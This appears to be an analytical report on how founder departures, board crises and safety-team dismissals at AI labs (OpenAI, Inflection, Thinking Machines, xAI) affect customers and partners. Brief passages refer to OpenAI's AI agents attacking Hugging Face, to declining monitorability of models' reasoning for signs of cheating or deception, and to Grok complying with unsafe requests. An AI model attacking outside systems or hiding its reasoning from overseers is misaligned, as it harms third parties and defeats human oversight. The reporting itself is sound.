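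The service appears to have kept running. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI's status tracker showed every system working on the Monday after the dismissal, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said publicly that the products were "operational and secure." One day's reading from a company's own tracker is weak evidence, but the result is not surprising, because keeping an existing model running depends much more on engineers on call than on a chief executive, and most of those engineers had only threatened to leave. OpenAI had faced more direct threats to its service earlier that month, when attackers flooded its servers with traffic and demand was so high that the company paused new subscriptions to the paid version of ChatGPT.

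Later in November, Altman told staff in a message that OpenAI published that the company "did not lose a single customer." Outsiders had no customer list to check this against. Altman made the claim within days of returning, too soon for most large customers to have moved even if they had decided to. A customer that sent half its new work to a competitor would also not have counted as lost. Altman wrote in the same message that the company "didn't lose a single employee," but he thanked Pachocki and two other researchers for rejoining, so he was evidently not counting people who had resigned and come back as lost.

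Customers' actions over the next few weeks are better evidence. *OpenAI Turmoil Pushes Customers to Diversify* (Dotan, 2024) found that many companies were looking to use other suppliers too, but were not dropping OpenAI outright. Senior leaders at Walmart reminded some technical staff to build on the company's internal platform, which can swap one model for another, instead of going directly to OpenAI. The networking company Aviatrix checked that its tools would work without OpenAI and kept using ChatGPT. Blueshift, which sells marketing software, told worried clients who called that it could switch to models from Amazon.

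The crisis was only one reason for this. Companies had already been looking for cheaper models suited to particular tasks, and Dotan writes that the turmoil reinforced that trend. Walmart said it had always aimed to build tools that worked with many models. The customers that coped most easily had made these arrangements before November, and many companies adopted buying from several suppliers as a lasting policy.

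OpenAI's sales kept growing. The Information reported that its annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) rose from $1.3 billion in mid-October to $1.6 billion about two months later. Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023* that it had reached $3.4 billion by the middle of 2024. These figures rule out a mass departure of customers, and they fit DeStefano and colleagues' finding that Japanese firms kept their customers after losing a chief executive. They can't rule out smaller losses, because the whole market was growing so quickly that a supplier could lose market share and still report record sales. Much of the growth also came from ChatGPT, whose individual subscribers were less likely than businesses to have a policy on supplier risk.

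### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee of the board, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review the dismissal. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including members of the previous board, and went through more than 30,000 documents. The company released a summary of their findings in March 2024 but not the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted.

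According to the summary that OpenAI published, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without warning the people most affected, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns, and had not foreseen that the decision would destabilise the company. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended, and OpenAI announced a whistleblower hotline, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and new board committees.

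The WilmerHale finding most relevant to partners was that the directors had not dismissed Altman out of worry about OpenAI's finances, how fast it was developing AI, whether its products were safe and secure, or the statements it made to customers, business partners and investors. This finding explains why the directors acted, but it does not establish that those statements were accurate, and the summary does not mention any check of them. It offers customers a little reassurance, because directors might be expected to hear of serious complaints. However, these directors had dismissed Altman for not keeping them properly informed, so they may not have known what the company was telling its customers.

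The summary also does not settle whether Altman was candid with the board. WilmerHale found that the board's original announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales," which means the directors did believe that Altman had not been candid with them. Without the evidence behind the summary, nobody outside the company can judge whether they were right.

There is also some reason to doubt the committee's independence. In the messages with Microsoft, Altman had proposed Taylor and Summers as directors, on the understanding that Taylor would handle the investigation. The staff letter had also suggested Taylor as a director. But Smith warned Altman in the same messages that Summers was "so mercurial" and would be deciding Altman's future. Altman accepted Summers anyway, which someone trying to guarantee a favourable result would not have done. OpenAI could have answered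 many of these doubts by publishing the full report.

Former directors Toner and McCauley still defended the decision to remove Altman in a May 2024 article for The Economist, Business Insider reported. They argued that his behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety procedures. (Both later testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media.) Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that Toner and McCauley had given the review plenty of evidence, and that they themselves had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact.

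The former directors' account and WilmerHale's finding on safety conflict less than that exchange suggests. Shear, who had asked the board for its reasons before taking the job, said it had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety." A board that doesn't trust what its chief executive tells it can conclude that it can't supervise safety, even if it has no objection to any particular model. If that was the directors' view, they were right that safety oversight was at stake, and WilmerHale's finding that no safety dispute caused the dismissal was also correct.

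### Resilience or a failure of governance

The steady service and rising revenue do not show that OpenAI is resilient, because the board gave in before the company had to operate for long without Altman, or at all without most of its staff. Employees threatened to leave but did not, so the five days provide almost no evidence about what would have happened to customers if 747 people had moved to Microsoft. Altman told staff afterwards that the leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me." That may have been true, but the letter suggests that OpenAI's key-person risk was severe, since most of the company had threatened to resign if Altman did not return.

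The evidence that OpenAI's governance could be overridden is stronger. Fan and Nguyen argue that the reversal showed the limits of the board's authority, and that business and financial pressure could override safety concerns. The events clearly support the first claim, but the second is more of an inference, since Shear and WilmerHale both said the dismissal was not about a specific safety concern. It is still reasonable, because staff and investors could have applied the same pressure to a board that was trying to stop a dangerous release.

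The board might still have won if it had documented its reasons, spoken to Microsoft in advance and lined up a successor whom the staff would accept. Nadella testified that he never got a more specific explanation than the public statement. According to Alliance for Justice's *OpenAI and the Pairing of Charities with For-Profit LLCs*, the charity's board did not anticipate how much power employees would have by threatening to leave. Directors at every lab now know about that power, which may make them more careful about how they dismiss a chief executive or less willing to try. OpenAI's directors were only partly defeated, since one of them stayed and Altman had to accept an investigation and go without a board seat for more than three months.

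Partners had different interests in the outcome. A business that mainly needed OpenAI's models to keep working was better off once the board backed down. A government or customer that relied on the charity's board to enforce promises about safety had seen the staff and the largest investor defeat that board within a week. Shear called the agreement "the pathway that maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved," according to Fortune (2023). That may have been true of the choices left by Tuesday, when the alternative was for most of the staff to move to a company the charity had no authority over.

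Microsoft would find it harder today to repeat its offer to hire OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's valuation had risen to $500 billion by October 2025, so matching the staff's shares would probably cost far more than $25 billion. OpenAI also now buys computing from several companies, including Amazon under a $38 billion agreement signed in November 2025. A future board that dismissed the chief executive would therefore depend less on a single partner's decision. It would still need enough of the staff to stay, which no change to OpenAI's corporate structure can guarantee.

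## Inflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI: founders leave young labs

In March 2024, four months after offering jobs to OpenAI's entire staff, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a much smaller lab. Two more young labs lost founders in early 2026. OpenAI hired three senior people from Thinking Machines Lab in January, and all eleven of Elon Musk's co-founders at xAI had left by the end of March. These three labs provide better evidence than OpenAI of what happens to customers after people leave, because OpenAI's employees only threatened to leave in 2023.

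### Microsoft hires Inflection's team without buying the company

Inflection made Pi, a chatbot built for supportive conversation. Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind, ran the company. Investors put in $1.3 billion in 2023 at a valuation of $4 billion. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, his Inflection co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the 70 employees.

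Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million without buying the company. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*, $620 million was for a licence to Inflection's models and about $30 million was for waiving any legal rights over the mass hiring. The licence was non-exclusive, as *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* noted, so Inflection could keep selling the same models. The total, which went to Inflection rather than to the people Microsoft hired, works out at about $9 million per employee, compared with the $32 million or more each that Microsoft had estimated for OpenAI.

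GZERO Media described the deal as very nearly an acquisition, but the difference matters to a lab's partners. A buyer usually takes on a company's contracts, debts and lawsuits, so customers can still hold somebody to their agreements, whereas a company that only hires the staff takes on none of these. Inflection still owed its customers what it had promised, but had lost most of the people who could deliver it. Hiring a team may also avoid merger review by competition authorities, and Bloomberg reported that the deal raised antitrust questions for this reason.

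Investors did reasonably well. Reid Hoffman, another of Inflection's founders, wrote that all of them would have a good outcome, according to om.co (2024), a technology blog. Hu and Varghese reported in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* that Inflection was using the fee to pay some investors 1.5 times what they had invested. At that rate, $650 million would cover only about $430 million of investment, a third of what Inflection had raised in 2023 alone, so the company couldn't have paid every investor on the same terms unless it had a lot of other cash.

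Pi's users fared worse. Inflection kept the chatbot online but said it would now focus on large companies. Marketing AI Institute reported that the company would continue under a new chief executive and make custom models for commercial clients. The people who had built Pi were now working on Microsoft's consumer products. Fortune (2024) reported that Pi had a million users a day, while om.co reported barely two million a month. If both figures are right, about half of Pi's monthly users used it on a typical day, so those who lost out were a small group of frequent users.

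Few businesses depended on Inflection enough for the deal to hurt them. Suleyman told Fortune that the company had not found an effective business model, and om.co wrote that most developers did not consider using its model. Those who did use it would be able to get the latest version, Inflection-2.5, through Azure. That version can keep working whoever leaves Inflection, but the licence could not provide a successor once the team that might have built one had left for another company.

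Suleyman's comment also suggests that the weak business helped cause the departures, rather than the reverse. A business customer assessing Inflection in early 2024 would have learned more by asking how the company made money than whether its founders were happy.

### Thinking Machines Lab loses three senior people to OpenAI

Mira Murati, OpenAI's interim chief executive for a weekend in November 2023, later left to start Thinking Machines Lab. The lab raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion. On 14 January 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that Thinking Machines co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz were returning to OpenAI, along with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the lab's founding team.

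The two companies gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati said publicly only that Thinking Machines had parted ways with Zoph. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) cites a Core Memory report that Murati had told staff the reason was "unethical conduct." In a memo to OpenAI staff, reported by Bloomberg, Simo wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday about possibly leaving, and that Murati had fired Zoph on Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about Zoph's ethics. Neither company explained the exit to Kahn and Goldman on the record, so outsiders cannot tell whether the allegation had any basis.

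The dispute matters less to a customer than it first appears. Simo said the hiring had been in the works for several weeks, so OpenAI was recruiting well before Monday's conversation. A disagreement about Zoph's conduct would not by itself explain why Metz and Schoenholz left at the same time. Both report to Zoph at OpenAI, which keeps the group together. Studies of inventors found that people who move together retain much of the value of their teamwork, so OpenAI probably gained more than it would have by hiring three people who had never worked together.

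Money is the most likely motive. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines employees told Kahn and Goldman that OpenAI was offering "insane packages" to people who returned. The researcher also described some frustration over product direction, which the company had since resolved, and suggested that Simo had seen a chance to disrupt Murati's fundraising. All of this comes from one unnamed person. Other staff were leaving too. Andrew Tulloch, another co-founder, had gone to Meta late in 2025, and reports named two more researchers as leaving the day after Simo's announcement.

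Murati replaced Zoph with Soumith Chintala as chief technology officer, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). The company's only product at the time was Tinker, a service for adapting openly available models to particular tasks, which it had released to a limited group in October 2025. The company continued to offer Tinker. In June, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) described a preview of "interaction models," a system for working with people. On 15 July the company released Inkling, the first model it had trained from scratch.

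Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) announced the release of the model's full weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone needs to run a copy. The company admitted that Inkling was not the best model available (Constantin, *Thinking Machines Inkling*, 2026) and offered it to businesses as a model to adapt. Releasing a large model six months after losing a chief technology officer is good evidence that the remaining staff could finish the work. It is weaker evidence that the departures did no harm, since some of the work may have been done before January and nobody knows how good Inkling would have been if those who left had stayed. The lab's next model will be a better test of how much the departures hurt it.

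Investors also remained interested in the company. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the company was negotiating to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion. That is more than three times its July 2025 valuation, but less than the $50 billion discussed late that year.

### xAI loses every founder except Musk

Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* reported on 28 March 2026 that the last two, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, had left. The Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years*, citing Business Insider, also reported that none of the eleven remained.

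Seven of the eleven founders who left xAI did so in the eight weeks after its merger with SpaceX. They included the leaders of image generation, the reasoning team and pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. SpaceX had acquired xAI on 2 February 2026 in exchange for shares, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. The other four founders left before the merger. According to Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, Kyle Kosic went to OpenAI in mid-2024, Christian Szegedy left in February 2025, Igor Babuschkin left that August to start a venture capital firm, and Greg Yang left in January 2026 for health reasons.

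Musk presented the exits as part of a planned reorganisation and told staff that some people are better suited to the early stages of a company. Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, reportedly resigned amid tension over demands to improve the models. In his farewell post, Ba gave a vaguer reason, a wish to rethink the big picture, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). The merger may also have made leaving easier, because it turned the founders' stakes into shares of a company that was about to go public.

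The Next Web concluded that xAI's problems were organisational, since the company had plenty of money and computing power. That is plausible, but its products were in trouble too. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) quoted Musk admitting on 12 March that xAI "was not built right first time around." Musk also acknowledged that its coding tools could not compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. People may have left because the products were behind, and the departures may then have delayed the products further.

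Macrohard is the clearest example of a departure holding up work. xAI meant it to be an AI agent that could do any office worker's job, and Toby Pohlen left after only a few weeks in charge of it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* that the project was then paused. If departures harm a lab through lost knowledge, the harm should appear in the work the leaver ran, as Pohlen ran Macrohard. But a pause within days could equally mean that xAI was reconsidering the project and that Pohlen left because of it.

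### What xAI's customers saw

None of these reports on the founders' exits mentions an interruption to Grok, but this is weak evidence because reporters covering resignations were not checking outage logs. It is more informative that xAI's government customers expanded their use of Grok while the founders were leaving and afterwards.

In July 2025, the US Department of Defense gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million and similar ones to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the last week of February 2026, when at least six of xAI's founders had left, the department agreed to allow Grok in classified settings. *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP report carried by Space War, described a sworn June statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. Stanley said that Grok was in use in Project Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting program, and had greatly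 increased efficiency. Government lawyers were using the statement to defend an xAI data centre's power supply against a lawsuit, so Stanley had a reason to describe Grok favourably. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on 31 August the Pentagon added Grok to GenAI.mil, a portal intended for more than three million staff and contractors.

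Many officials objected to Grok on other grounds. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that in November 2024 the National Security Agency found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with some other models. Officials elsewhere thought that xAI had not tried hard enough to find weaknesses by attacking its own model, and that the sources of its training data were difficult to trace. A team at the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, warned that Grok was broadly prone to complying with unsafe requests when it ran without added safeguards. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, resigned partly because safety had become an afterthought in the department.

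These warnings make it hard to blame xAI's safety problems on the founders' departures. Ten of the eleven still worked there when the NSA did its review. At least eight were there in the summer of 2025, when Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and later that year, when users were generating sexual images of real people without their consent. Ba led safety work, so his exit could have made matters worse, but even before he left, the founding team's stability was not a sign of good safety practice. In a March letter to the defense secretary, US senator Elizabeth Warren likewise based her objections on Grok's outputs and the agencies' warnings (Warren, 2026).

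The Pentagon's decision seems to have depended more on contract terms than on the staff or the warnings. xAI accepted the military's demand to use its model for any lawful purpose, which Anthropic had refused. The department was also adding several companies' models to the same portal, and an official told Vincent that it did not want to depend on any one vendor. A customer that can switch to Gemini or ChatGPT has less reason to worry about staff departures at xAI.

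SpaceX's stock market listing raised $75 billion. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reported that SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, had complained that the filing did not mention the founders' exits. The group wanted to know whether SpaceX had considered lowering the value it assigned to xAI. SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had already advised investors to be cautious about them. But SpaceX had just paid $250 billion for xAI, and investors could reasonably expect it to tell them that most of the lab's founders left within two months, even though the exits were widely reported.

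### Why young labs are more exposed, and what protects them

Young labs are at greater risk partly because a few people hold much of the knowledge. A bigger lab is more likely to have a second person who understands how a given training run works. Inflection had about 70 employees, fewer than a tenth of OpenAI's staff in November 2023, so Microsoft could hire most of them in a single deal. But xAI was much better funded than Inflection or Thinking Machines Lab and lost a larger share of its founders, so size is only part of the explanation.

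A lab with little revenue also struggles to match a rival's offer. Kahn and Goldman explain that young labs can offer shares that might one day be worth a fortune, but that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic can add large cash payments or shares that staff can sell much sooner. Established labs also get priority when buying chips. A young lab can partly make up for this by devoting most of its chips to research, because it has few customers to serve. Some young labs have lost founders anyway. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, raised $1 billion in 2024 and still lost its co-founder Daniel Gross to Meta.

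One departure can then make others more likely. Venture capitalists dislike it when founders leave, so an exit can make it harder to raise the money that would persuade the remaining staff to stay. Established labs are less vulnerable because they have revenue from customers. Thinking Machines appears to have avoided the worst of these effects, but it had raised $2 billion the previous summer and did not need new investors that month.

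A wealthy owner protects a lab from running out of cash. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), an amended filing, shows that its AI segment, which includes the social network X, had an operating loss of almost $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) gives the segment's revenue as $818 million, so it spent about four dollars for every dollar of revenue. SpaceX also invested $7.7 billion in AI equipment and buildings that quarter. The $75 billion from its listing would cover investment at that rate for more than two years. An independent lab with those losses and no founders left would have struggled to find anyone to fund them.

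SpaceX can also buy expertise to replace what xAI lost. xAI hired two people from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, and SpaceX then obtained an option to buy Cursor. At the listing price, the shares in the filing's example would have been worth about $60 billion. Because SpaceX acquired xAI outright, it took on the lab's staff and its obligations, including the lawsuits and investigations over Grok's images, whereas Inflection's customers had no such owner to rely on.

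But a rich owner has its own priorities. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported that SpaceX's AI group laid off about 60 people, most of the team working on Grok Imagine, its image and video tool. A business that had built on that tool would have more reason to worry about those layoffs than about the founders leaving. The group also depends more on Musk now that the other founders have left, and Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) argued that his outside activities could threaten SpaceX's government business.

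A product that others can run protects customers even if the lab fails. Inflection's licence allowed Microsoft to offer its models on Azure. The published weights of Thinking Machines' Inkling offer more protection, because customers do not depend on any single company to keep providing the model. A customer that has downloaded the weights keeps the exact model it tested, whoever leaves Thinking Machines and whatever the company later charges. But Inkling has 975 billion parameters, so running it takes a lot of expensive hardware, and most small customers would have to pay a hosting company to do it. They would also need somebody else to correct its faults, and if Thinking Machines closed, there might never be a better version.

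## OpenAI, 2024 to 2026: safety researchers leave or are dismissed

Departures from OpenAI are a bigger worry for safety than for continuity of service. The company is far larger than Inflection or Thinking Machines Lab, so losing a few researchers to a rival does not threaten its service. Between May 2024 and October 2026, OpenAI dissolved three teams that worked on AI risks or on its mission, reportedly split up a fourth, and lost most of their leaders. It also dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

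### Six changes in two and a half years

The Superalignment team studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. AGI Readiness worked on preparing OpenAI and society for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Mission Alignment explained the company's mission to its staff and the public. Preparedness assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

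| Date | Team or leader | Stated reason | OpenAI's reply | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Leike said products had taken priority over safety | Altman agreed that there was more to do and promised to do it | Other research teams; co-founder John Schulman replaced Leike, then left by August |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness, led by Miles Brundage | Brundage wanted more independence and fewer limits on publishing | OpenAI welcomed Brundage's plan to do independent research | Other teams; the chief economist took over economic research |
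| February 2026 | Mission Alignment, led by Joshua Achiam | Routine reorganisation | OpenAI made Achiam "chief futurist" | Other teams; Achiam had left by August |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | A restructuring that merged safety with research | Research chief Mark Chen said safety staff would shape decisions earlier | Mia Glaese took charge of research and safety, with Saachi Jain as interim head of safety systems |
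| August 2026 (reported) | Preparedness, led by Dylan Scandinaro | Streamlining before a stock market listing | OpenAI denied disbanding the team | Separate leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks, all reporting to Jain |
| By October 2026 | David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports | A "broken" culture | OpenAI said it was strengthening controls and slowed down when needed | Unclear |

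Some of these changes moved people within the company. In the Preparedness case, nobody appears to have lost a job, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report. Scandinaro stayed to work on the risks of self-improving AI. The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that separate leaders now handle separate risks, but disagree about whether Preparedness is still a team.

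The change was also less abrupt than it sounds. OpenAI had reassigned the first head of Preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that when the next head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in 2025, a spokesperson already described the work as spread across several teams. Responsibility for catastrophic risks has therefore changed hands at least three times in about two years, and a government that wanted to discuss those risks with OpenAI would have had to find a new contact each time.

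Robinson's exit may matter more to partners than its place at the bottom of the table suggests. Customers and officials read a lab's safety reports when they decide whether to use a new model, and Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's reports, would know how closely they matched the internal evidence. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) quotes Robinson describing the culture as "broken". That is a serious complaint from someone in that job, though it does not identify any report as misleading.

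### What the people who left in 2024 alleged

Leike, who joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), Leike also said that OpenAI had starved the Superalignment team of resources. This complaint concerns the pledge OpenAI made when it announced the team in July 2023, which was to give it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be spent over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months.

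No published figure shows how much of that computing the team received, so outsiders cannot measure the shortfall. No customer's contract depended on the pledge, but a partner can learn from how a lab treats a public promise once it becomes expensive to keep. Leike co-led the team, so he was in a good position to know how OpenAI treated this one.

In his reply, Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do." Altman and Brockman then wrote in a longer joint post that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI, and promised to continue safety research aimed at different timescales (reposted on a developers' forum as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*). Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI would fold the Superalignment team into its broader research.

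In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left in April, said that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained by late August. The roughly 14 departures removed nearly half of the group but would add less than two percentage points to OpenAI's overall attrition rate, based on the 770 employees it had in November 2023.

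The count is an estimate by one former employee, Kokotajlo, who acknowledged that some of those who remained had found similar work on other teams. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about AI risks was crucial. Goldman noted that prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought that AGI was decades away and that the AGI safety community exaggerated the danger. If they had been right, OpenAI would have lost little of practical value through the departures. The Hugging Face attack two years later made their view much harder to defend.

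Besides the departing researchers' general complaints, there was some evidence that OpenAI rushed safety testing. In *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Meyer (2024) cited sources who said staff had just nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before its launch. OpenAI released the model in the same week that Leike resigned.

Many of those who left said much less than Leike, and in early 2024 they had a financial reason to stay quiet. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and estimated that this meant giving up at least 85% of his family's net worth, The Decoder reported. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public. In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter protesting that confidentiality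 agreements still prevented them from raising concerns about risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for giving few details, though the agreements may explain why.

Those terms make quiet departures from this period almost impossible to interpret, since a researcher who left without complaint may have been content or may have agreed to stay silent. They also make Kokotajlo's criticism more credible. He was willing to give up most of his family's wealth to be free to voice it, which suggests that he believed it, though he could still be wrong.

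Brundage's departure in October fits the pattern less well. Brundage objected to growing restrictions on what staff could publish, but mostly criticized AI companies in general and still encouraged people to work at OpenAI. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial. Meyer suggested a more ordinary motive as well, because OpenAI had gradually given parts of Brundage's job to newly hired senior staff. The company offered funding, computing credits and early access to models for Brundage's later work, so it probably did not regard Brundage as an enemy.

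Axios wrote in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) that the May resignations were at least as likely to be the "last gasp of dissent" as a sign of a wider divide. More resignations followed, and OpenAI kept hiring people who cared about safety, some of whom came into conflict with the company in 2026.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

Tomek Korbak had previously worked at Anthropic. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. At OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni worked partly on monitorability, the extent to which overseers can read a model's reasoning for signs that it intends to cheat or deceive. Current models write out much of their reasoning as text before they answer, but some newer designs could make it harder to read.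 Korbak had investigated why OpenAI's Astra models had become less monitorable.

Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents at the labs. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack independently, and METR published its findings in late August.

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (relayed in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI told CBS News that the three had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

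The researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had never knowingly dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also denied giving The Information the material for its September article about a less monitorable design, arguing that the leak had damaged their work.

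Korbak said that OpenAI explained the dismissal only verbally, and that the reason it gave was how Korbak communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni had been trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which required talking to people at other organisations. According to the letter, Balesni coordinated this with board members and senior executives, checked in with managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

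An executive had given Wang access to an email inbox for recruiting. Wang asked the IT department to end that access once the work was finished, but the department did not. Wang later opened a sensitive message by mistake, because the software mixed that inbox with Wang's own, and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI responded on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also wrote that it had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter," according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that there were several violations, and did not link them to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

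The two accounts agree on more than their tone suggests. Korbak acknowledges extensive contact with METR, and Wang acknowledges opening the email. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the rules allowed what the researchers did. OpenAI calls its policies "clear", while the researchers write that the company was developing policies for the investigation "in real time". Dated copies of the policies and messages would probably settle much of the disagreement, but OpenAI has not published them.

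OpenAI has also not disclosed what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it, or what the breach "beyond" the letter was, though a company may have good legal reasons to say little about former employees. According to rumours inside the company, the three had shared a memo to the board. They wrote that nobody had ever put this allegation to them. Without details from OpenAI, an outsider can't tell whether it punished a serious leak or punished people for doing their jobs, and the answer could differ among the three.

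Strict treatment of a leak is not necessarily a bad sign for a partner, because cloud providers and large customers share secrets with labs and need the labs' staff to protect them. But a partner that cares about candour also wants OpenAI's staff to speak freely to METR, whose investigators depend on employees to explain what the investigators are seeing.

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff in disputed circumstances before. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. Aschenbrenner later said publicly that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. In early 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive after she opposed a plan for erotic content in ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different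 employees this week* reported that the company gave sexual discrimination against a male colleague as the reason, which the executive called "absolutely false." These cases help to explain why colleagues might believe the researchers, though they don't show who was right in October.

### How fear can silence people who stay

Korbak and colleagues were more worried about their former coworkers than about their own jobs. They argued that if people could be dismissed for behaviour that had been normal a month earlier, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed.

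Unclear limits on what staff may say can silence far more people than the company dismisses. A researcher deciding whether to tell an outside evaluator about a worrying test result can say everything that clear rules permit, but when the rules are unclear, it is safer to say much less. This is particularly true for someone whose shares could become much easier to sell after a stock market listing. Speaking up benefits everyone the model might harm, but only the researcher risks dismissal.

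Turnover figures would not show any of this. In a company of 5,000 people, three dismissals add 0.06 percentage points to the attrition rate. Frightened staff might leave less often, because they would rather keep quiet and wait for their shares to pay out. In Hirschman's terms, the company would lose voice without more exit. A partner who tracked only resignations would think things had improved.

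There is little direct evidence that this happened at OpenAI. The researchers reported that colleagues were afraid, but people who have just lost their jobs are not neutral observers. OpenAI said it encourages "spirited, critical" debate about safety. Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. If far fewer signed a similar petition now, that would suggest that fear had spread, although people might also decline to sign because they disagreed with it.

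Staff who left earlier had described other pressures to keep quiet. Kokotajlo told Goldman in 2024 that staff who tried to publish research on AGI risks faced a "chilling effect" and that the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what they could publish. If he was right, staff were already cautious before the 2026 dismissals, and it would be hard to detect how much caution the dismissals added.

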